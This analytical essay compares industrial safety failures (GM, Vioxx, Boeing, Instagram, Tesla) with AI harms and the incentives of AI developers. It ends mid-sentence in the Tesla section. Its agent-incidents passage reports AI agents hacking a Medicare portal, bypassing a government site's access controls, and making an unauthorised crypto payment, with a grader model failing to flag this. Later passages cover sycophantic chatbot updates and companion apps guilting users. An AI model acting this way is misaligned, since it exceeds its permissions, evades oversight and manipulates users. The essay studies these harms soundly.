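The failure at GM carries over to AI to the extent that outsiders can't check the product themselves. A lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia exposed the changed switch in 2013 by comparing X-rays of an old one and a new one. Courts can order AI developers to hand over documents too, but a user can't buy two versions of a hosted model and take them apart. A developer can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI repeatedly did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which makes it hard to know which version gave a harmful answer.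 Open-weight models are easier to check, because anyone who has kept the old files can compare them with the new ones.

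## Vioxx and harm that takes years to see

Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis. It raised the risk of heart attacks, and Merck withdrew it nearly four years after publishing the first trial that pointed to the danger.

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. In the 1990s Merck and a rival, Searle, each developed a drug that mostly left COX-1 alone. Searle's drug, Celebrex, which it marketed with Pfizer, won American approval in December 1998, about five months before Merck's Vioxx. Both companies advertised heavily to patients as well as doctors. The cardiologist Eric Topol noted in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it, and that annual sales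 had passed $2.5 billion.

Scientists had reason to worry before large trials produced any results. COX-2 in blood vessels helps make prostacyclin, a substance that reduces clotting, and both new drugs lowered the traces of it in people's urine. The review *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* describes researchers as already "primed" to expect heart problems.

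### From the first trial to the withdrawal

Merck's VIGOR trial gave 8,076 arthritis patients either Vioxx or naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But about 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues presented the difference as a lower rate on naproxen and suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does (*Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*, 2000).

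The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule out that the difference came from naproxen preventing heart attacks. But naproxen would have had to prevent three-quarters of them to explain a fourfold difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which analyzed all the trials and observational studies its authors could find, estimated that naproxen reduced the risk by about 14 percent.

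The published figures were also incomplete. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the editors of the journal that had published VIGOR, reported inaccuracies in the trial's heart data. The VIGOR paper had left out three heart attacks, all among Vioxx patients. Including them would have made the difference fivefold. Bombardier and colleagues replied that these heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date for counting them.

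Celebrex's makers also published six-month results showing fewer ulcers when they already had full-year results showing no advantage over older drugs (*Reporting bias in medical research*).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Vioxx before VIGOR finished, and it reacted slowly to the new evidence. Its committee of arthritis experts took almost two years to hold its first meeting on the possible danger, a delay that *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of these drugs, calls hard to explain. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck in a letter that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart attacks and that the naproxen explanation was only a hypothesis. In April 2002 Merck added VIGOR's heart findings to the drug's label, but Vioxx stayed on sale.

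Merck compared Vioxx with a placebo in a trial called APPROVe, which it had set up to see whether the drug prevented colon polyps. Of about 2,600 patients, 3.5 percent of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 percent of those on placebo. Topol wrote that the danger came to light "only by happenstance". Nissen (2006) reports in *ADAPT* that the safety board recommended stopping the trial and that Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

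In 2006, the journal that published the APPROVe paper corrected it, removing the claim that the extra risk became significant after 18 months of use, because the statistical test didn't support it. The review *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* repeats the original claim, which suggested that people who had taken Vioxx for less time were safe.

Merck could probably have known about the heart risk much sooner. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* combined the results of the trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000 they covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as on the comparison drugs or placebo. The plausible range was wide, from 1.2 to 4.3 times, but even the low end meant a higher risk. The calculation needed only data that existed in 2000, although it had the benefit of hindsight about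 which drug and which side effect to look for.

Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. Researchers at the FDA and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They applied the extra risk seen in trials to the amount of Vioxx that Americans had taken, rather than counting cases. In their own study of patient records, the odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for people on Vioxx as for people on Celebrex, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.10 to 2.32. The true number of extra cases could therefore lie well outside the published range.

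It is also unclear how much of this was due to the race with Celebrex. Sales of $2.5 billion a year gave Merck a strong reason to believe the naproxen explanation, but a monopolist with the same sales would have had the same reason. The rivalry more plausibly increased the number of people exposed, since both companies were advertising to patients who might have done as well on an older drug. It also helped produce the evidence, because each company ran a trial of about 8,000 people to prove that its drug was easier on the stomach. Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault. Vioxx is a very good example of a harm that is hard to see, but the claim that competition caused the safety failure is unproven at best.

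### Why no single heart attack pointed to Vioxx

A heart attack caused by Vioxx was harder to trace to the product than a phone fire is, because a 65-year-old with arthritis can have a heart attack for many ordinary reasons.

In the APPROVe trial, about 0.78 in every 100 people on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with 1.5 in every 100 on Vioxx. A doctor with 200 similar patients would expect one or two such events a year if none of them took the drug, and three if they all did. But even if none took it, chance alone would produce three or more events in about one year out of five, so a careful doctor could fail to notice that Vioxx had doubled the risk.

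Only a comparison of large groups can reveal such a harm. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual risk and d is the increase to be detected. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. For an increase from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, the formula gives 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.001², or about 158,000 people in each group. Because d is squared, detecting an increase half as large takes four times as many people.

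VIGOR had about 4,000 patients in each group, enough to detect a fourfold difference in heart attack risk but far too few to detect a 10 percent increase, such as from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Yet if 20 million people took a drug that raised their risk by that much, it would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks.

### Agent intrusions and other harms that leave traces

AI can cause harms at both ends of this scale. When an agent breaks into a computer system, there is almost never an innocent explanation, and the break-in usually leaves a record, though someone still has to read it.

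In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to reconstruct what happened next.

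The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

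OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this was "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government also added to the delay, though by much less. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

Other cases followed the same pattern. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour under a voluntary scheme described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed most of them only months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, on 26 June, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had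 given it and made a payment, which OpenAI did not find out about until September.

In another June case, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the work automatically, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. This is worse than just failing to detect the behaviour, because a model that gets a good grade for breaking in is more likely to do it again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

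The traces may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, when testing its Astra model, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. Investigators who had only a list of the websites an agent visited would find it harder to tell whether the agent knew it was breaking the rules.

The Medicare breach still came to light fairly quickly compared with earlier industrial cases. The table shows the time from the first dated sign of trouble until the product stopped causing harm or, for the Medicare portal, until repairs were under way.

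| Case | First sign | Fix | Lag | Source of each date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 7 | Fires soon after sales began on 19 August 2016 | Sales end, 10 October 2016 | About 7 weeks | Lee and Lee; Samsung |
| Medicare portal | Breach, 19 June 2026 | Repairs under way, 14 September 2026 | About 3 months | Information Age, both dates |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | Grounding, March 2019 | Under 5 months | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both dates |
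| Vioxx | VIGOR published, November 2000 | Withdrawal, 30 September 2004 | 3 years 10 months | Bombardier and colleagues; Nissen |
| GM ignition switch | Notice to dealers about stalls, February 2005 | Recall, February 2014 | 9 years | Valukas, both dates |

These lags depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot responded slowly in a simulator, would make the 737 MAX's lag more than six years. The order of the rows mostly fits the idea that people correct a harm faster when they can easily tell that the product caused it. GM fits less easily because anyone can see a car crash, though people couldn't see that the switch had disabled the airbag.

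Some AI harms are also hard to trace to their source. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about criminals who used AI-generated videos of him to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him, and some fans sent money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists this as an example of an AI incident. A victim eventually notices that the money has gone, but can't easily tell which company's model made the video.

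### Delusion, dependence and loss of skill

Some people fear that long conversations with a chatbot can feed delusions, or that users come to depend on it and withdraw from other people. Others expect professionals to lose skills that they hand over to AI. These harms would be diffuse, like the harm from Vioxx. People had delusions, felt lonely and got worse at their jobs before chatbots existed, so an individual case is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Lawsuits over teenagers who died after using chatbots are partly disputes about whether the chatbot caused the death.

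In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That amounted to hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Wired report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, or how many would have been just as ill without it. Some may have got help because of ChatGPT.

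Stanford HAI describes two studies of companionship with chatbots. In one, researchers gave several models 368 prompts that people seeking companionship might write. The models encouraged attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, more often than they set limits. In the other, Zhang and colleagues examined more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app, and sorted the harms into six types, including verbal abuse and self-harm. The excerpts came from an online community of users, who may have shared the most striking ones. Both studies show that the behaviour exists, but neither measured how much worse off users were than similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

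Loss of skill may be harder still to notice, because it can happen when nothing has gone wrong. Gilbert (2026) observes in *When Medical AI Works Well* that some of the most important consequences of medical AI may appear when it works as intended. Suppose that after years of working with AI, radiologists miss a tumour in 1.1 percent of the scans they read without it, up from 1.0 percent before they started using it. Detecting the change would again take about 158,000 scans in each group. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year would need almost eight years to collect enough for one group.

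Patients in the APPROVe trial took the same pill for years, so when heart attacks accumulated, it was clear what they had taken. But someone who has used a chatbot for three years may have talked to a dozen versions of it, and a slow harm may not appear until the version that caused it is gone.

### What developers can measure and outsiders cannot

Developers can observe far more people than Merck could. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07 to 0.077 percent. By the same rule of thumb, detecting this would take about 2.3 million people in each group. No drug trial comes close to that size, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users could give two versions to randomly chosen groups and compare them within weeks. This would show which version was worse, but the developer would need a group of people who don't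 use a chatbot to learn whether both versions were worse than none.

Usage logs also record only what people type, not how they are doing. To find misbehaviour it did not foresee, OpenAI uses AI models to search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood got worse. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This is a sensible way to find answers that annoy people, but it seems much less suited to finding dependence or delusion, since a user may be delighted when a chatbot agrees that he is a prophet.

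Outsiders can't run these searches. Researchers usually test models with their own prompts, which may be unlike real use or which the model may recognise as a test. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public collections of conversations as a partial substitute for a developer's private logs. Public chats come from real users, but people in a crisis may be unlikely to share theirs. Developers have also become more secretive in general. Their average score on a transparency index reported by Stanford HAI fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about the effects of models after release.

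That leaves outsiders counting incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. Members of the public submit media reports to the database (Booth, 2026), and human editors review them. Stanford HAI warns that it favours English-language news and prominent cases. The OECD automatically gathers news reports in many languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

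Neither count can show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. If the use of AI doubled while incidents rose by 55 percent, the average use would have become safer. The counts may also have risen because more journalists are looking for such stories. Most importantly for slow harms, both counts include only events that somebody thought worth reporting. Counting newspaper stories about individual heart attacks among Vioxx users in 2001 would have revealed almost nothing about the drug.

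Other dangerous industries have incident-reporting systems instead of relying on newspapers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine such systems, which differ in such things as who must report, whether near misses count and what happens after a report. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has acknowledged that AI companies have no common standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a security breach. A standard would help most with harms that involve an event to report, like the Medicare breach.

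For slow harms, the Vioxx failure carries over to AI almost entirely. A developer that sees an ambiguous sign of danger in its own data has as much reason as Merck had to prefer the innocent explanation. A randomised trial against placebo finally settled the question for Vioxx. No one requires AI developers to run a similar comparison, and outsiders lack the users and logs to run one on the scale that developers could.

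Withdrawing a suspect product quickly can also destroy evidence of whether it caused harm. In December 2004 Pfizer announced that a trial of Celebrex had also shown extra heart problems. Researchers testing Celebrex and naproxen against Alzheimer's disease then stopped their own trial early, and Nissen argued that the way they stopped it left data nobody could reliably interpret. A developer that replaces a suspect model overnight protects its users, but it may never find out how the old version affected them unless it keeps the logs and follows up with the people who used it.

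## Social media and a race with no approval step

Merck needed the FDA's permission to sell Vioxx, but Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat have never needed permission to release or change an app. Their engineers can test a new feature on a sample of users, see whether those people spend more time on the app, and extend it to everyone within days. Most users pay nothing, and the companies earn their money from advertisements, so they compete for attention.

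Frontier AI resembles social media more closely than it resembles aircraft, cars or drugs. American AI developers also release products without prior approval, update them constantly and give away basic versions. The harms people blame on social media, such as lost sleep and depression among teenagers, are diffuse too.

People who dislike a social media app may also keep using it because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average the students wanted $59 if the others stayed on it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. This effect is probably weaker for chatbots, which people mostly use alone.

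### A copied feed and a postponed safeguard

In August 2020 Instagram launched Reels, an endless feed of short videos much like TikTok's. According to a strategy memo from that October, which the New York Times reported on a year later, losing American teenagers would mean losing Instagram's supply of future users. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported on another internal document, according to which people spent 17.6 million hours a day watching Reels, compared with 197.8 million on TikTok. Meta said the figures were out of date and didn't cover the whole world.

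Meta later used this rivalry to defend itself in court. The Federal Trade Commission had accused it of holding an illegal monopoly, and in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that it didn't have one, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time. Without TikTok, Meta probably wouldn't have built Reels when it did. Whether Reels made teenagers worse off is harder to say, since many of them would otherwise have watched similar videos on TikTok.

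The other choice was whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would have made it harder for adult strangers to contact them. Meta's researchers recommended the change in 2019. In a court brief that Time reported on in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs suing the social media companies allege that Meta's growth team estimated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change. Meta said the plaintiffs had relied on cherry-picked quotes. It made the change for new users under 16 in 2021 and extended it to existing accounts in 2024.

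Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes a similar accusation about like counts. In 2020 Meta tested hiding them, after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers. The states alleged that Meta expected hiding like counts to cut its advertising revenue by 1 percent and then declined to make it the default. Meta has long said the test results were inconclusive.

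The decision on like counts is weak evidence about competition, because a monopolist wouldn't want to lose 1 percent of its revenue either. The delay over private accounts is better evidence, because a teenager who lost interest in Instagram could open TikTok the same evening, and Meta's strategy memo shows that the company was already worried about losing teenagers. But the growth team's estimate doesn't show where Meta thought they would go.

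The companies offered protections that hardly affected how much people used the apps. TikTok's internal documents show that a reminder after an hour of use reduced average teenage use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The documents became readable in 2024 because of a faulty redaction in a Kentucky court filing. On Instagram, only 0.165 percent of teenagers turned on a prompt to take a break. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram, testified that his manager told him not to worry about such figures and said the team existed partly to protect the company against future lawsuits.

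### How much harm social media does

Meta had run its own experiment, a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to the same plaintiffs' brief, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and has said that the method was flawed. The objection is plausible, because people know when they have quit Facebook and may report feeling better because they expect to. But every experiment of this kind has the same problem.

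Academic experiments found small effects in the same direction. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The group's well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A much larger experiment, which Allcott and other academics ran with Meta before the 2020 election, found that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

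These experiments took individuals off social media while their friends stayed on, so they can't show what happens when a whole community adopts an app. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, comes closer by studying Facebook's arrival at American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. Facebook then had no algorithmic video feed, and the study covered college students rather than 13-year-olds, so the result may not apply to Instagram today.

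Researchers have argued most about the surveys of teenagers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 of them in 2019 and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being, or a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that this analysis combined social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at around 0.2, or about 4 percent of the differences. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, objects that neither figure shows what caused what, because teenagers who are already depressed may turn to social media more.

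The experiments haven't settled the argument. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in a 2024 review and got an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the review included studies in which people gave up social media so briefly that withdrawal might have made heavy users feel worse.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an effect this small matters. Suppose 10 percent of teenagers have symptoms bad enough to need treatment, and social media makes everyone's mental health worse by 0.09 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a normal distribution, the share needing treatment rises to about 11.7 percent. Among 20 million teenagers, that is more than 300,000 extra cases, even though hardly any individual would notice the change. The real number could be close to zero or much higher, because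 nobody has measured the effect on teenagers well, and the average effect can be small even if social media harms a few people badly.

### Two verdicts and a settlement that depends on rivals

Much of the states' case concerned what Meta had told the public, so they could win without settling this scientific dispute. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta called its platforms safe for children when it knew they weren't. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

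The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive platforms. It awarded only about $6 million, judging by the combined figure in The Next Web (2026), but thousands of similar claims were pending. Meta had long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, but judges and juries were now accepting that the law didn't protect a platform's design.

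A federal trial over the states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas separately announced a settlement of more than $1 billion, so some reports put the total at $18 billion (sums from JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

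At least $12.1 billion of the multistate sum is guaranteed, and the rest depends partly on what Meta's rivals do. So do some of Meta's duties to users under 18:

| | If Meta is bound alone | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
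| Duration of these limits | Five years | Ten years |

Only a parent can relax the limits. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Other terms don't depend on what rivals do. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and let teenagers choose a feed in chronological order. It must also let an independent auditor see its data and internal documents.

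The rivals can trigger the stricter limits by signing binding agreements with the states, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or adopting the rules voluntarily and having an auditor certify them. Meta owes the extra money only if its most profitable rivals also face comparable payments. If this never happens, Meta keeps about $5 billion, according to the court documents that PPC Land (2026) analysed.

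Meta defends these conditions by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app will move to another (The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*). Meta would then lose users, and the teenagers wouldn't get much more sleep. AEI, a think tank, makes the less charitable point that equal rules would remove the competitive disadvantage of changing alone. Both explanations fit the conditions, and both are consistent with the models in which a company won't slow down unless its rivals do. The conditions also give the states a multibillion-dollar incentive to pursue TikTok and YouTube. But if the rivals hold out, American teenagers could lose the time limit and night block after five years.

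The guaranteed payments, about $1.2 billion a year, amount to less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue. The changes to the apps may therefore matter more, and critics have found gaps in them. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said that infinite scroll remains (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute noted that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the results themselves.

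Even this correction was slow. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked the company's research on teenagers in 2021, but a binding limit on teenagers' use of Instagram took another five years.

### The same claims against ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, seven weeks after the settlement, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Like the New Mexico case, the eight suits rest mainly on consumer protection law. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, and then misled them about its safety. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

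The first two claims closely follow the Meta cases, with ChatGPT's agreeable personality in place of likes and notifications. But ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas most of what a teenager sees on Instagram comes from other users. That should make Section 230 less useful to OpenAI, and The Next Web reported in June that courts had already rejected it as a defence for chatbots. The states also make some demands that have no counterpart in the Meta settlement, such as a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

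Officials have also blamed competition. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said that America must win the AI race but that laboratories can't deceive customers "in their rush for market share" (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Florida, which had sued in June, attributed the harm to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The states will need internal documents to prove these accusations about motive, as they did against Meta.

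OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It wants rules that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and Meta makes much the same argument about social media. OpenAI also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

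If that average is right, most teenagers use ChatGPT far less than they use TikTok. But a low average doesn't rule out harm to a minority. If 95 percent of teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and 5 percent for 110 minutes, the average would still be 15 minutes. The lawsuits are mostly about people like those 5 percent.

Companion apps, which offer a character to befriend, are a closer match to social media. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

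Researchers have learned less about what this does to people. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, not how long they used it. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more, and Odgers raises the same problem about social media.

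Meta is also involved in both disputes. In 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. They cited internal Meta rules that had let its chatbots "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" (Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*). Meta said those passages were mistakes and removed them. The August settlement leaves AI chatbots out of its definition of new competitors. If Meta's time limits send teenagers to a chatbot, Meta's stricter duties can still take effect without the chatbot's maker accepting the same limits, however popular the chatbot becomes.

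### What a chatbot company earns from attention

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best evidence that the incentives of social media have reached AI. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became much more flattering. Before launch, some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, then withdrew it within days. A social media company that keeps whatever increases time on the app can make the same mistake, since people may like something that is bad for them.

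That November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This reporting links a safer product to lost users more directly than anything in the eight states' public statements. But the growth goal doesn't show that OpenAI removed a safeguard to reach it.

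Some companion apps seem to go further. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional tactic to keep them talking. In experiments with adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

However, unlike Instagram, AI developers earn much of their revenue from subscriptions and businesses, which gives them a reason to be careful. A company that uses a model to check invoices wants correct answers in as few steps as possible, and it can switch developers if the model flatters its staff or invents a payment. Subscriptions also weaken the incentive to hold people's attention, because an extra hour of conversation with someone on a flat monthly fee uses expensive computing power and brings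 in no more money.

A subscriber who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel, though, as OpenAI saw when users demanded GPT-4o back. OpenAI's business is also becoming more like Meta's. In early 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans, while Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, promised to keep ads out of Claude. The failure therefore carries over most to companion apps and free chatbots that depend on users' attention, and much less to models that businesses pay for. A developer may use the same underlying model for a blunt assistant sold to accountants and a flattering one offered to teenagers.

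Correction may at least come sooner for AI than it did for social media. The states sued Meta 13 years after Instagram's launch, while Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's. The states also now have a legal strategy that has worked, though it would do little about an open-weight model that someone runs as a companion on a home computer.

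## Tesla, Cruise and fixing by software update

A patch is a software change made after a product's release. Makers of social media apps, office programs, cars and AI models all patch their products regularly. Patching lets a firm fix faults quickly, but a firm that expects to fix a product later has less reason to finish it before selling it.

### Why it can pay to sell first and fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models this trade-off for ordinary software, with a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether ten thousand people install it or ten million, so a $2 million patch works out at $200 per user in the smaller market and 20 cents in the larger one. A kettle maker that spends $20 on each faulty kettle gets no such saving. In the model, a software monopolist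 therefore releases its product with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods, and spends more on repairs.

This can be good for society, because users get the program sooner. The monopolist in the model waits longer and removes more bugs than would be best for society. An earlier version of the paper (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) adds a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then always enters the market sooner than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but the firm also invests more in patching.

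Early release looks much worse if the bugs hurt people who don't use the program. Suppose a program is worth $1 a day to each user, and its bugs cost each user 30 cents a day until the firm patches them. Each user gains 70 cents for every day the firm releases it earlier. If the bugs also cost strangers $1 per user per day, society loses 30 cents per user per day, but customers will still want the program.

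Firms also learn from early users. August and Niculescu (2013) quote Microsoft's claim that error reports from customers helped it eliminate more than half of the errors in Office XP with one update. Finding those errors in a laboratory would have cost more and taken longer.

Rivalry seems to speed up the repairs as well. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues studied security flaws shared by several companies' programs and found that companies responded both to direct rivals with the same flaw and to companies in other markets that had it. An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), estimated that competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and that the risk of another company's patch revealing the flaw to attackers brought it forward by about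 24 days.

The pattern may be different for free products. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, examined 586 web browser flaws and found that companies patched them faster when the market was more concentrated, unless one company was too dominant. In Jo's model, a monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have nowhere else to go. When there are two firms, each can win many users by being more secure, but this gain shrinks as more firms enter. With four equal firms, each one's security is about 13 percent lower than with two. Free chatbots resemble browsers in this respect, so adding more AI developers won't necessarily make any of them patch faster.

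### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars in the United States with Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Tesla could send the new software over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a garage. In its filing, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", though it did not accept all of the regulator's analysis.

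That regulator, NHTSA, had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people. In more than half of those for which investigators could measure how long the hazard was visible, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver's attention.

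Competition is also a doubtful explanation because other carmakers in the same market chose stricter designs. Tesla may have thought a less demanding system would sell better, but NHTSA's findings concern the design, not Tesla's reasons for it.

The patch enlarged the warnings on some models and increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on. It also suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), about 90 percent of the cars had the patch by the first quarterly report in May 2024, and almost 99 percent had it by the end of 2025.

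Whether the patch worked is another matter. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry, announced in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had it. A letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides them into three types:

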